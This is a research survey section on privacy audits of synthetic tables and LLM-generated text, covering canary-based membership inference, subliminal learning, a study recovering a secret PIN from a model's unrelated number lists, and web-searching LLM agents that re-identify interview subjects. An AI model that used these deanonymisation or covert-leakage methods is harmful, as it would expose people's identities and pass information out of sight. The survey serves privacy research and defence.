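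Error-free software can still protect people less than they assume if its unit of privacy is too small. If a bank claims ε = 1 per transaction, an audit that adds and removes single transactions would confirm the claim, even though that guarantee means almost nothing for a customer with 190 transactions. The auditor has to add and remove whole customers to find the problem. The accounting tools that accompany the new version of AIM can handle people who contribute several records, but the data holder has to request this.

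*When Privacy Guarantees Meet Pre-Trained LLMs* (Maurya and Priyanshu, 2025) examined synthetic financial documents from a language model that its developers had fine-tuned on company filings from 2023 and 2024. The developers claimed ε = 8 per document, but Maurya and Priyanshu found phrases, dates and transactions that appeared linkable to outside sources. American listed companies normally file an annual report and three quarterly reports a year, so a fact about one company could appear in eight documents over two years. The guarantee for that fact would then weaken to ε = 64. The filings were public, so no confidential information leaked in this case.

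### "When Privacy Isn't Synthetic"

In *When Privacy Isn't Synthetic*, Mustaquim, Kotal and Yi (2025) reported leakage "even when the generator is trained with differential privacy". Their attacker draws many synthetic rows, groups similar rows into clusters, and takes the most central row of each cluster. The attack counts as a success if that row is within a set distance of any real record. They tested six generators on four public tables. Two of the generators, PrivBayes and PATE-GAN, are meant to be differentially private.

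The attack most likely detects facts about the population. Clusters form where many people are alike, so the row at a cluster's centre describes a common kind of person, and in a table of 48,842 census records a real person will usually be close to it. The researchers fitted every generator to the whole table, so they had no records from people outside the training data to compare against, which is how memorisation is separated from ordinary statistics. A program that had never seen the table and wrote its rows from published census figures could also score well on this test, even though its ε for that table would be zero.

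The researchers' own figures fit this explanation. Their list of distances shows that about 90% of PrivBayes's central rows on the census table were within 0.052 of a real record, although they say that fewer than 10% of the central rows from the two private generators were within 0.1 on the census and bank tables. By this measure, PrivBayes was about as close to the real data as CTGAN and TVAE, which have no privacy guarantee. One would expect this from a generator that reproduces common combinations well.

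The privacy budget may also have been loose, since the paper reports no ε and relies mostly on default settings. A large ε would permit leakage but wouldn't show that any occurred.

The software may also have been faulty, since audits have found privacy flaws in public versions of both private generators. The distance measure is a poor way to detect such flaws. By that measure PATE-GAN was the safest of the six generators, because its central rows were the furthest from the real records on both the census and bank tables, yet all six PATE-GAN implementations in the earlier audit broke their privacy guarantee.

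Other researchers made a similar mistake in a working paper on how the US Census Bureau's differentially private system would affect the drawing of electoral districts. After the Bureau released a demonstration of the system in April 2021, experts in differential privacy and cryptography published *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* in response to the working paper.

None of these explanations would refute the theorem. Refuting it would take an attack on a procedure that satisfies the definition, with true-positive and false-positive rates that break the corresponding limit. Mustaquim and colleagues measured neither rate. Audits of PrivBayes, DPWGAN and PATE-GAN did find rates that broke the claimed limits, but this shows that the software did not satisfy the definition at the claimed ε, whether because of a coding error or a flawed proof for that algorithm. Mustaquim and colleagues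 recommend private training whenever possible and say that audits cannot replace formal differential privacy.

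## Audits of synthetic text from language models

An attacker can search a synthetic table for rows that match a target on a few columns. Synthetic text has no columns, and almost every sentence in it is new, so auditors have had to find other ways to trace a single source record.

In most audits of synthetic text, researchers plant canaries in the private text, fine-tune a language model on it, and try to detect the canaries using only the model's synthetic text.

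### Word pairs in film reviews and news

Meeus and colleagues used this design on 43,296 excerpts from film reviews and on 120,000 news articles. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B with LoRA, which saves compute by training a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. For each dataset they prepared 1,000 canaries and planted about half, usually 12 copies of each. They then generated as many synthetic texts as there were real ones.

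Their strongest attack counts pairs of neighbouring words in the synthetic text and uses the counts to estimate how likely each word is to follow another:

P(word | previous word) = (count of the pair + 1) / (count of the previous word + V)

Suppose the synthetic text contains 20,000 different words and a canary includes a pair of rare words that the generator would not otherwise write. The attack gives the pair a probability of 1 in 20,000. If training on the canary leads the generator to write the pair twice, the probability roughly triples. The attack multiplies the probabilities of all the pairs in the canary, then divides by the average result from four reference generators, two trained with the canary and two without it. The division corrects for canaries made of common words, which score highly whether or not the generator trained on them.

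Meeus and colleagues report headline AUCs of 0.71 for film reviews and 0.66 for news. Their full results include slightly higher AUCs, 0.74 and 0.68, for canaries that were real reviews or articles. At a 1% false-positive rate, the attack identified 10% of those planted reviews and 5% of the planted articles.

The synthetic text contained few long copies, so a data holder who searched it for copied sentences would have found little cause for concern. When each canary appeared 16 times in the training data, about 29.6 of the word pairs in a 50-word canary also appeared somewhere in the synthetic text, compared with 28.0 when the canary was left out. Eight-word sequences from the canary almost never appeared in either case. Attacks that looked for synthetic texts similar to the canary reached AUCs of only 0.51 to 0.60.

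An attacker who could query the fine-tuned model did far better than one who saw only the synthetic text, with AUCs between 0.91 and nearly 1. Meeus and colleagues measured the gap by varying the number of copies of each canary. A canary needed about eight times as many copies to be as exposed through the synthetic text as through the model (16 copies compared with two), and closer to 16 times as many at low false-positive rates.

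The gap between attacks on the model and attacks on its synthetic text also depends on the type of canary. When the canaries were real film reviews, the attack on the model found 15% of them at a 1% false-positive rate, and the attack on the text found 10%. For canaries that a language model had written to be unpredictable, the figures were 97% and 4%.

### Odd canaries

Auditors who attack models directly usually choose canaries with very high perplexity, which means that a language model predicts them poorly. A model can't fit such texts using general patterns, so it has to store their details, which an attacker with access to the model can detect. In the experiments by Meeus and colleagues, the attack on the model improved steadily as perplexity rose, while the attack on the synthetic text improved at first and then fell to the level of guessing.

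A language model generates text one word at a time, each based on the words before it. When prompted for a positive film review, it starts the way film reviews start. If a canary opens with gibberish, the model will almost never generate that opening, so it has little chance to reproduce the rest, even if it has memorized the whole canary.

Meeus and colleagues hypothesise that a canary that begins like an ordinary review and ends strangely avoids this problem, because the generator often writes similar openings, which make the memorised ending more likely. Most of their results fit this hypothesis. They kept the overall perplexity fixed and varied how many of a canary's 50 words came from a real text. For film reviews, the AUC was 0.67 with no real words, 0.76 with 30, and 0.74 for canaries that were entirely real. For news it was 0.69, 0.71 and 0.68, but only 0.65 with ten real words. Mixed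 canaries also lost their advantage at a 1% false-positive rate, where entirely real canaries did best for reviews and entirely artificial ones did best for news.

The most exposed canary in their film-review test was of this kind. It began as a comment on a romantic comedy, then included the phrase "Embed from Getty Images" twice. The phrase appeared in the synthetic reviews only when the generator under attack had trained on the canary, and even then the longest matching passage covered 52 of the canary's 296 characters.

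The most unusual record in the clinic's table was the easiest to find, but prompting a language model for an ordinary review makes it less likely to produce text like its most unusual training examples.

### A second model as the detector

In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues at Google (2026) replaced word pairs, a crude summary of a text, with a second language model. They fine-tuned Gemma 3 12B, an openly available model with 12 billion parameters, on about 465,000 emails from the energy company Enron, which became public during a federal investigation. They planted 3,000 canaries, kept another 3,000 as controls, and generated 100,000 synthetic emails. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of Gemma 3 12B on the synthetic emails and measured how much more likely each canary was under this second model than under the original Gemma.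 A canary may slightly change the wording of thousands of synthetic emails without appearing in any of them, and training the second model on those emails combines the small changes.

The result is meaningful only if the second model never saw the canaries directly, and the paper is inconsistent on this point. Its pseudocode lists the planted canaries among the inputs to the second round of training, but the main text and the appendix both say that the second model trained on the 100,000 synthetic emails. The pseudocode is probably a mistake, because the results support the text. The first model, which did train on the canaries, revealed some types of canary almost perfectly. A second model that had also trained on them, over five passes through the data, should have revealed about as much, but it revealed much less.

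Mitchell and colleagues generated their canaries by prompting Gemma for plausible Enron emails at different temperatures. Temperature controls how often a model picks unlikely words. At 0.8, the canaries read like office correspondence about propane deliveries. At 2.0, they start as emails and drift into nonsense, much like the canaries with an ordinary beginning and an odd ending. The team did not need to look at the private emails, so the canaries themselves reveal nothing about them.

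The table shows the share of planted canaries that the attack found in the synthetic emails.

| Canary | Copies | Found at 1% false positives | Found at 10% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written at temperature 2.0 | 10 | 32.7% | 64.5% |
| Written at temperature 0.8 | 10 | 17.2% | 40.2% |
| Real beginning, odd ending | 10 | 17.2% | 39.4% |
| Real emails | 10 | 12.3% | 31.5% |
| Random tokens | 10 | 2.4% | 17.1% |
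| Written at temperature 0.8 | 3 | 2.8% | 16.6% |
| Written at temperature 2.0 | 3 | 2.4% | 14.3% |
| Real beginning, odd ending | 3 | 2.1% | 16.0% |
| Guessing | | 1% | 10% |

The word-pair attack found between 1.1% and 1.8% of the same canaries at a 1% false-positive rate. This comparison is a little unfair to Meeus and colleagues, whose version also uses reference generators. Mitchell and colleagues left those out of both attacks to test a single release, which is what a data holder would have.

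They also tried to reconstruct text. They gave the second model the first 50 tokens of a canary, had it generate the next ten, and counted a success if the result was within a few edits of the true ending. To allow for lucky guesses, they subtracted the successes on the control canaries. The second model completed significantly more of the planted canaries than of the controls, although it had seen only synthetic emails. The paper plots the numbers instead of listing them. Canaries written at temperature 0.8 were the easiest to reconstruct, even though those written at higher temperatures were easier to detect. The attack always takes the model's most likely continuation, which rarely matches the nonsensical text produced at higher temperatures.

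### Releasing the text or the model

Both studies found that withholding the model gives real protection. Mitchell and colleagues measured leakage with μ, as Ganev and colleagues did for MST and AIM. With 3,000 canaries in each group, the highest estimate they could get was 7.17, which means perfect detection. Attacks on the fine-tuned model reached that maximum for the best canaries when each had ten copies. The best attack on the model's synthetic emails reached 2.5.

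Meeus and colleagues point out that attacking the synthetic text can never be easier than attacking the model, because anyone who holds the model can generate the text. The gap in difficulty depends partly on how much text the attacker has. Meeus and colleagues' word-pair attack improved when they generated more synthetic text than there was real text. Mitchell and colleagues used 100,000 emails throughout, so their results don't show how fast the gap would close with more text.

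The text is still worth auditing despite this gap, because a data holder who attacks the model and finds heavy leakage learns little about leakage through the text. The canaries that work best in one test may also be useless in the other. In the Microsoft experiments, a canary's exposure through the model was only weakly correlated with its exposure through the text (0.20 for reviews and 0.23 for news).

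### Subliminal learning

Mitchell and colleagues suggest that the faint traces in synthetic text may be related to subliminal learning, which Alex Cloud and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2026. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises the experiment. Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a trait, for example by telling it that it was obsessed with cats, and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student" model on the numbers alone, and the student sometimes picked up the obsession.

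According to *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026), subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a teacher model's trait from its synthetic text, persists when researchers filter the data for the right format but disappears if teacher and student come from different base models. Researchers disagree about the cause. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reviews two proposals. One is that certain tokens are linked inside the model, so making one more likely also affects another. The other is that the trait is passed on at the few positions where teachers with different preferences would choose different tokens. The paper argues instead that the student learns to imitate a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the model's internal activations. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) found this kind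 of imitation only in students whose teachers had been steered, not in students whose teachers had only been prompted.

The Google audit meets the known conditions for the effect. The team fine-tuned both models from Gemma 3 12B with LoRA. If the same mechanism is at work, an attacker who used a different base model would find much less, but Mitchell and colleagues didn't test this.

A simpler explanation is that the second model may have learned from imperfect imitations of the canaries, without any hidden signal. The canaries made up 6.4% of the training emails and shared a prompt with the real ones. A generator that reproduced this mixture would write about 6,400 canary-like emails among its 100,000, or roughly two for each planted canary. With three copies of each canary in the training data instead of ten, it would write fewer than one per canary. However, outright copies should have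 helped the word-pair attack, which barely beat guessing. A second model with a different starting point would be worth testing, because the two explanations predict different results for it.

A similar leak can happen without any training. In *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026) put a four-digit PIN in the prompt of Qwen3-8B, another open model. They told the model to keep the PIN secret and asked it for lists of random even numbers. They discarded every list that contained the PIN or a close variant, then used about 20 of the remaining lists to work out which PIN made those lists most likely. This recovered 24 of 50 PINs exactly, each from 10,000 possibilities. The attack needs the same model and nearly the same prompt, and it has been shown only where both the secret and the output are numbers. Still, when a prompt contains seed examples,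 checking the output only for copied details may miss a leak.

### Ten copies or one

A sceptic can say that the main results of these audits exaggerate the danger, because most people's messages don't appear ten times in a dataset. Mitchell and colleagues supply the best evidence for this objection. When they cut the number of copies from ten to three, the share of canaries found at a 1% false-positive rate fell from 17–33% to 2–3%. They report no test of synthetic text with a single copy, and such a test would probably have found almost no canaries.

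However, some private information recurs. Replies quote earlier emails, and signatures repeat a phone number in every message. Mitchell and colleagues present repeated canaries as a test of secrets that small groups share. The test is imperfect because it uses ten identical copies, while real people reword things. But it is a better guide than a single copy to the risk for a phone number in a signature.

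Audits can also detect records that appear only once in the training data. In *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text*, Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) planted real records once each. They fine-tuned a model with about one billion parameters on hospital discharge summaries, social media posts about drug side effects, financial news, or EU legislation. For each setting, they produced 100 synthetic datasets, some with a target record in the training data and some without, and tested 32 measures of how closely a synthetic dataset resembled the target. Without differential privacy, the best measure reached AUCs of 0.79 to 0.83 on three of the four collections and 0.64 on the discharge summaries. On the first three, it identified 34% to 61% of the targets at a 5% false-positive rate.

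Sun and colleagues picked the best measure after seeing the results, which makes the attack look stronger. When they chose it without looking at the test data, the AUC was still 0.76 to 0.79. The size of the collections probably matters more, because a single document can have a lot of influence in a small collection. The largest had 5,102 records, so one record made up at least nine times as large a share of the data as ten copies did among the Enron emails.

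On the social media posts, randomly chosen records were as easy to detect as unusual ones. On EU legislation, however, the attack detected 50% of the unusual documents and 12% of the random ones at a 5% false-positive rate when both kinds were tested against the same controls. Sun and colleagues also tested whether length, oddness, near-duplicates or the density of names and numbers predicted which records would leak. None predicted this well, though the groups of records were too small to reveal weak relationships.

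Amin and colleagues split real datasets in half at random without planting anything in them, generated text from one half, and compared how often details from each half appeared in that text. After they fine-tuned a small Gemma model on financial documents full of fictitious personal details, 763 details that belonged to only one record reappeared in the synthetic text. Of these, 492 came from the half used for training and 271 from the unseen half. Since the split was even, about 271 of the 492 were probably coincidences too, leaving roughly 220 real leaks. Their membership attack on the same data had an AUC of 0.63.

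The leakage was far worse when a language model rewrote each text individually. Amin and colleagues told one of Google's Gemini models to avoid copying sentences and to leave out personal details. They then compared the 5% of originals least like any others with the rewritten texts by meaning. The AUC was 0.93 for comments on *New York Times* articles and 0.86 for tweets. The canary-based audit scored 0.51 on both, so it would have missed this leakage. In a collection of postings, 116 of the 121 personal details that survived rewriting came from the half that the model had rewritten. Although every source text appeared only once, each rewritten text depended on a single source, so other records did not mask that source's influence.

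The objection therefore holds for a model fine-tuned on hundreds of thousands of emails, but not for small collections or for rewriting. With that many emails, a message that appears once is hard to find in the synthetic text with any attack tried so far.

### Audits under differential privacy

Mitchell and colleagues' experiments with differential privacy are less relevant to synthetic text than their other results. They trained a smaller model, Gemma 3 1B, with DP-SGD on emails that contained one copy of each canary, and attacked the model itself instead of its output. The noise was also very small, with a standard deviation of 1/256 of the maximum gradient length. This gives a formal guarantee of μ ≈ 13,000, or about 570 on less pessimistic assumptions. Neither guarantee offers meaningful protection, since an attacker can already detect almost everything at a μ of 7.

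Even so, most types of canary fell below a measured μ of 1.35, which the team treats as worrying and which corresponds to finding 75% of members at a 25% false-positive rate. Only canaries written by Gemma stayed above it. A little noise can therefore defeat many attacks without providing any real guarantee, and an auditor who used only the other types of canary would have approved this model.

Amin and colleagues tested the synthetic text itself, with DP-SGD at ε = 10. The number of unique personal details that reappeared from the financial documents fell from 763 to 26. Of those 26, 15 came from the training half and 11 from the other half, which is about what coincidence would produce. None of their own tests found significant leakage, but the canary-based attack found a weak signal on one dataset, with an AUC of 0.56.

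Sun and colleagues report that differential privacy cut the average AUC for fine-tuned models from 0.80 to 0.59, and that the best attacks still scored between 0.52 and 0.65 at budgets from ε = 4 down to 0.5. They read this as leakage that survives the noise, but much of it may be luck. On the financial news, the best AUC rose from 0.60 at ε = 4 to 0.65 at ε = 0.5, when stronger protection should have lowered it. At ε = 0.5 and a 5% false-positive rate, they report finding 16% of the targets. In their game the target replaces another record, which doubles the effective ε to 1 and limits the share an attack can find to about 14%. Either the software breaks its guarantee or the 16% is partly chance. Each test had only about 50 targets, so 16% is eight records, and picking the best of 32 measures after seeing the results tends to select lucky ones.

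None of the three teams trained a second large model on text from a differentially private generator, the attack most likely to find any remaining leakage. Because the second model would depend only on the synthetic text, post-processing applies, and the usual limits on membership inference would cap the attack's success. These limits are strict at ε = 1, at least for canaries that appear only once, but they rule out almost nothing at ε = 10, the setting that Amin and colleagues tested.

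## Linking sanitised and synthetic text back to people

Canary audits test whether a source record influenced the released text. Most people have the simpler worry that someone who knows a little about them could find their record in the release and read the rest. The neighbour who reads patient 8's diagnosis from row F does this with a table. Researchers have tried the same attack on synthetic text and on sanitised text, which is real text with names and other identifying details removed by a program.

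### An attack that starts from three facts

Xin, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2025), in *A False Sense of Privacy*, built the attack in four steps:

1. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open language model, splits each original text into single claims, such as "She does not finish her sentences."
2. The attacker receives three of these claims, picked at random and paraphrased, because someone who knows a person rarely knows the exact wording of their file.
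3. A retrieval model, which places texts with similar meanings close together, searches the release once for each claim. The attacker takes the document that wins the most searches to be the person's record.
4. Llama checks each original claim against that document and rates it as the same information, similar information or unsupported.

The average rating, rescaled, gives the share of the original information that the attack recovered. Three members of the team rated 580 claims by hand, and the correlation between their ratings and Llama's was above 0.9. A standard measure of shared wording did much worse, giving the untouched originals a privacy score of 0.71 out of 1.

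### Exam cases and real conversations

The team used two datasets. MedQA consists of questions from the US medical licensing exam, and the team treated the patient description in each as private. WildChat contains real conversations between users and ChatGPT, which the team summarised and then split into claims.

The researchers sanitised both datasets with several tools, including Microsoft's commercial Azure service, which blanks out identifiers. They also made synthetic versions by fine-tuning GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, with and without differential privacy.

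| Release | MedQA: recovered | MedQA: exam accuracy | WildChat: recovered | WildChat: topic match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 85% | 69% | 85% | 0.92 |
| Azure, identifiers removed | 74% | 67% | 74% | 0.96 |
| Sanitised and paraphrased by GPT-4o | 67% | 67% | 62% | 0.57 |
| Sanitised repeatedly by GPT-4o | 47% | 62% | 54% | 0.92 |
| Synthetic, no differential privacy | 48% | 61% | 17% | 0.63 |
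| Synthetic, ε = 1,024 | 10% | 42% | 12% | 0.45 |
| Synthetic, ε = 3 | 8% | 41% | 12% | −0.46 |

Exam accuracy is the share of questions that Llama answered correctly when given the released patient description instead of the original. Topic match compares the mix of requests in the released conversations with the original mix. A perfect match scores 1, and a release no closer to the original than an even spread over all topics scores 0.

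The original text scores only 85%, partly because the search sometimes picks the wrong record, so Azure's 74% is only 11 points below the score with no protection. Differential privacy stopped nearly all the leakage but ruined the text. Llama answered 44% of the exam questions correctly with no patient description, and did worse with the differentially private ones. In one description generated at ε = 3, the patient has no abnormalities on examination but, a few sentences later, has tenderness throughout his back and a mass in his abdomen.

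Most of the loss on MedQA appeared even at ε = 1,024, which gives almost no privacy guarantee, so strong privacy was not the main cause. MedQA has 11,450 training questions, fewer than the minimum Ponomareva and colleagues give for private fine-tuning. Xin and colleagues acknowledge that better private methods may reduce the loss.

### How much of the 48% is a leak

MedQA's patients are exam cases, so no real person could be exposed, and exam writers tend to describe typical presentations of a disease. The team also gave GPT-2 each record's question and correct answer before it wrote the patient description. If the answer is schizophrenia, a model will probably describe a young adult who hears voices, whether or not it trained on that record. On WildChat, where GPT-2 did not get these prompts, the attack recovered only 17%.

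Some of the leaks the team lists are very general. The attack matched a 56-year-old woman with a swollen knee replacement to a synthetic 42-year-old with a swollen knee, and the leaks included "Middle-aged woman" and "Right knee problem". The scoring also favours such matches, since a claim rated "similar" sits halfway up the scale. A synthetic patient who resembled the real one in every respect, without matching her exactly in any, would score 50%.

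Xin and colleagues controlled for guessing only in part. They measured how much of a record the attacker could work out from the known facts alone, and got 20% on MedQA and 35% on WildChat. The known facts therefore don't explain the 48%, but medical knowledge and the prompts might. The team did not compare members with non-members, as Golob and colleagues did on tables. They could have had GPT-2 write patients for MedQA's 1,273 separate test questions and checked whether the attack recovered less. *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures* (2025) makes the same criticism of measures that score how close a release is to the original data without a baseline.

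On WildChat, the baseline contradicts the paper's headline. The attacker inferred 17% from the synthetic conversations, half of what it could infer without them, so this attack provides no evidence that they leaked anything.

The objection is much weaker for sanitised text, because the release still contains the person's own record with pieces missing. After Azure had removed the identifiers, three paraphrased facts led to the right record 79% of the time on MedQA and 82% on WildChat. General knowledge can't explain these rates. But some of the facts were laboratory results or pressures measured inside the heart, which no neighbour would know. When the attacker instead had the first three claims in a record, usually including age, sex and main complaint, the rate on MedQA fell to 62%.

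The 74% also measures how much of the record survives, not whether a stranger could tell whose it is. Krčo, Yao and colleagues (2026) measured re-identification in *RAT-Bench*. They wrote synthetic medical, chatbot and meeting transcripts about people whose combinations of details came from US census samples, ran twelve anonymisation tools on them, and had GPT-4.1 guess personal details from the resulting text. A person counted as re-identified if the model recovered a direct identifier, such as a phone number, or enough other details to narrow the US population to fewer than about five people.

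By this measure Azure was the best of the twelve. It cut re-identification from 100% to 22% when the text stated details plainly, and from 98% to 33% when it stated them in unusual ways. With Presidio, Microsoft's free tool, the rates were 41% and 77%. Azure did better partly because it also deleted harmless text. The test included only people chosen because they were easy to identify, so the rates would be lower for the general population.

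### Language models that find the name

Xin and colleagues' attacker looks for the record of a known person. Several studies from 2026 instead use a language model with web search to identify the person behind a record.

In December 2025 the AI developer Anthropic published 1,250 redacted interviews with professionals about their use of AI. The next month Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, reported linking six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works, which in some cases pointed to a single interviewee. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, tried to identify 33 of the scientists and judged that their system had named nine correctly and two incorrectly. Nobody outside Anthropic can confirm these matches.

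Lermen and colleagues tested the system on 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, so that they could check its answers. After they removed the links and other direct identifiers, the system named 226 users correctly and 25 wrongly, at a cost of one to four dollars per user. In a larger test, they searched 89,000 Hacker News accounts for the owners of 987 LinkedIn profiles. With the confidence threshold set so that 99% of its answers were right, the system found 45% of the owners, while an older statistical method found 0.1%. Lermen and colleagues note that people who link their accounts openly are easier to find than people who try to hide, so these rates are probably too high for careful users. People who write more are also easier to match. Among Reddit users who discussed films in two sets of forums, the system matched 3% of those who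 discussed one film in both sets and 48% of those who discussed ten or more in both, at 90% precision.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested synthetic text. They collected public facts about 822 real people who had held question-and-answer sessions on Reddit, then used GPT-5.4-mini to write a fictional interview with each. Reviewers removed every personal name, but the five best model set-ups still identified the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Each interview was based on a single person, as were the rewritten texts in Amin and colleagues' tests.

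With web search switched off, three open-weight models named between 15% and 28% of the people, using information learned in training. A data holder who checks only what a search engine can find would miss these cases.

Unlike the attackers on synthetic tables, the models could also identify which of their guesses were reliable. Of the answers that the six strongest search-enabled set-ups marked as high confidence, 89% to 97% were right.

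The people in this test had public web pages and had sought an audience, so the results don't estimate the risk to an ordinary person. Wen and Li went through all 1,250 of Anthropic's real interviews and could verify matches for 43, or 3.4%. Errors can also do harm. When a model had the right person in its search results but still got the answer wrong, it named another real person 82% of the time.

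Re-identification may not require an attacker. Wen and Li cite *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026) for the finding that a model can identify someone during an ordinary analysis without being asked to.

### What removing identifiers achieves

Wen and Li tested defences on 143 of their interviews, all of which at least one set-up had identified. Masking names, places and similar entities with Presidio lowered the attackers' average success rate from 75% to 62%, but at least one attacker still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. Most of the identifying information is ordinary description, such as a job combined with a project and a time period, and Presidio has no category for that.

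Replacing true details with plausible false ones cut the average to 34%, although several models detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. Telling the models not to identify anyone cut it to 22%, but this safeguard depends on the attacker's cooperation. In 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, the name had already appeared in its search results.

Rewriting text protects privacy better when the data holder first tries to identify people from it. In *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification*, Li, Wen and Li (2026) used a web-searching model to find which details could identify each speaker, then had a language model rewrite only those passages. They tested this on 53 of Anthropic's interviews whose speakers they had already re-identified.

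| Method | Re-identified, out of 53 | Research content kept |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 26 to 40 | 96% |
| Rewriting guided by a fixed list of eight attributes | 3 to 14 | 73% to 75% |
| Rewriting guided by a search for identifying details | 0 to 7 | 69% to 76% |
| Differentially private word replacement, ε = 10 | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private word replacement, ε = 140 | 4 to 10 | 59% |

The re-identification ranges cover three attacking models. The private method's ε applies to a single token, so a whole interview has almost no formal protection at any setting in the table. At ε = 10, the method reduced re-identification to zero only by destroying the text. The guided rewriting has no formal guarantee. Li and colleagues warn that a stronger model may identify people that these three missed, and a data holder cannot recall text after publishing it.

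### Private records about nobody

For some purposes, a developer can avoid the problem by inventing the people in its data. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, generated 1.4 million records, including medical notes, legal files, bank documents and messages. For each record, they drew a first name from a US Social Security list and had a language model invent the rest of the profile, then a type of document and the situation behind it. The model wrote the document and revised it up to three times, and the program kept revisions that scored well on realism and variety. In a blind test, reviewers judged 113 of 128 generated records natural and coherent, compared with 111 of 128 written by people.

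The records are useful for building and testing sanitisation tools because the team knows every private detail in them. The team asked models to remove some details and keep others. GPT-5 did this perfectly on 70% of the easier records and 13% of the harder ones. On the easier set, it removed 90% of the details it was asked to remove, but it missed at least one in about a quarter of the records, and one can be enough to identify somebody. A model with four billion parameters, trained on 37,000 of the team's examples, did about as well. It is small enough to run on a user's own device, so the text never has to leave the device.

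Language models can reproduce real people's details from their training data, so Kim and colleagues checked whether the invented people exist. A web search on 100 profiles turned up some shared names but no real match, and a search on about 1,000 more found no matches. This is reassuring, but the true rate of matches could still be as high as about 0.3%, or some 4,000 records in the whole set, and a web search can't find people with no online presence.

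The larger limit is that the records don't represent any real population. The program drew ages, incomes and blood types evenly at random, 95% of the profiles are of people outside the United States, and one model wrote two-thirds of the records. Kim and colleagues rule out using them for clinical decisions or financial analysis. Like other data with no sensitive source, the records can't be used to estimate how often patients have a given illness or learn what people ask a chatbot about it.

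## Synthetic instructions in alignment training

Alignment training depends on knowing what real users ask for, which developers can't learn from records about invented people. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns from pairs of instructions and good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare several answers to the same instruction, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Both methods start from a large set of instructions, and their source matters.

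In *Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models*, Yu, Kairouz and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned two copies of LLaMA 7B, an openly available language model, on 180,000 instructions each. They trained one copy on instructions from users of Chatbot Arena, a public website for trying out chatbots, and the other on instructions from FLAN, a public collection built from standard language-processing exercises. GPT-4 then compared the two models' answers to 800 other instructions from Chatbot Arena and preferred the model trained on users' instructions 68.9% of the time.

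### Labellers and memorisation

Alignment training exposes users' instructions to annotators, who read them to write or compare answers. The finished model may also memorise instructions and repeat them to strangers. Training the model with DP-SGD limits memorisation but doesn't prevent annotators from seeing the instructions before training starts.

Yu and colleagues searched for sensitive information in 12,472 instructions from a Chatbot Arena dataset whose publishers had already tried to remove conversations with identifying information. GPT-3.5 flagged more than 6,000 pieces of text as possibly sensitive. The team checked 150 from each of six categories by hand, and the share that was actually sensitive ranged from 21% for full names to 41% for job titles, which suggests well over a thousand in all. One user, for example, had asked for a professional profile and listed a current job,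 its location and 19 years at a previous company.

Removing such details first is an incomplete answer. If people do the removing, they have to read the instructions, and automatic tools miss things.

### Cluster and count

The Google team replaced the instructions with synthetic ones before any annotator saw them. In the first of two stages, they applied ordinary private fine-tuning to LLaMA 13B, training it on the 180,000 real instructions with LoRA and a variant of DP-SGD, and sampled one million synthetic instructions from the resulting model. LLaMA's original training data predates the conversations, so the model could not have seen them before fine-tuning.

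The noise distorts the mixture of requests, so the second stage corrects it:

1. A program converts every synthetic instruction into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups the million instructions into 1,000 clusters.
2. Each real instruction casts one vote for the cluster whose centre is closest to it.
3. The program adds bell-curve noise with a standard deviation of 10 to each cluster's count.
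4. It draws synthetic instructions from each cluster in proportion to the noisy count and discards the rest.

Suppose 900 real instructions fall nearest to a cluster of questions about Python, and the added noise changes the count to 907. To build a set of 180,000 synthetic instructions, the program keeps 907 from that cluster. If hardly any real instructions fall nearest to a cluster of incoherent text, the program discards most of that cluster.

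This correction uses very little of the privacy budget, because each instruction adds one to a single count. The fine-tuning used ε = 5.94 and the whole process ε = 5.98, with δ at 5 × 10⁻⁷. The average cluster gets 180 votes, so noise of about 10 has little effect on it, but the same noise would overwhelm the count for a rare kind of request. If only three real instructions fell in a cluster, its noisy count would be negative about 38% of the time, and the program would then drop the cluster. Developers who care about unusual requests, including dangerous ones, would have to get them some other way.

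Private fine-tuning with DP-SGD clips large gradients, which long instructions tend to produce. With a low clipping limit, Yu and colleagues' generator wrote instructions that were too short, so they had to choose a limit high enough to avoid this but low enough to keep the noise down.

### How well the synthetic instructions worked

GPT-3.5 answered all the instructions, real and synthetic, and the team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on each set. The table gives the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred the resulting model to the one trained on FLAN.

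| Training instructions | ε | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Real, private training | 5.94 | 60.7% |
| Synthetic, before resampling | 5.94 | 62.7% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 2.91 | 65.6% |
| Synthetic, resampled | 5.98 | 67.8% |
| Synthetic, resampled, 300,000 instructions | 5.98 | 68.1% |
| Real, no privacy | none | 68.9% |

Yu and colleagues report that resampling raised the win rate from 62.7% to 68.1%, a relative gain of 8.6%. That comparison is between sets of 180,000 and 300,000 instructions. At equal size, the relative gain is 8.1%, or about five percentage points. Resampling helped more than doubling the privacy budget, since the resampled set at ε = 2.91 beat the raw set at ε = 5.94.

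Training on synthetic instructions also works better than training privately on the real ones. The researchers suggest this is because private training on real data must also protect the answers, which are much longer than the instructions. Once the synthetic instructions exist, a developer can collect answers to them and train on them without adding more noise, because post-processing doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

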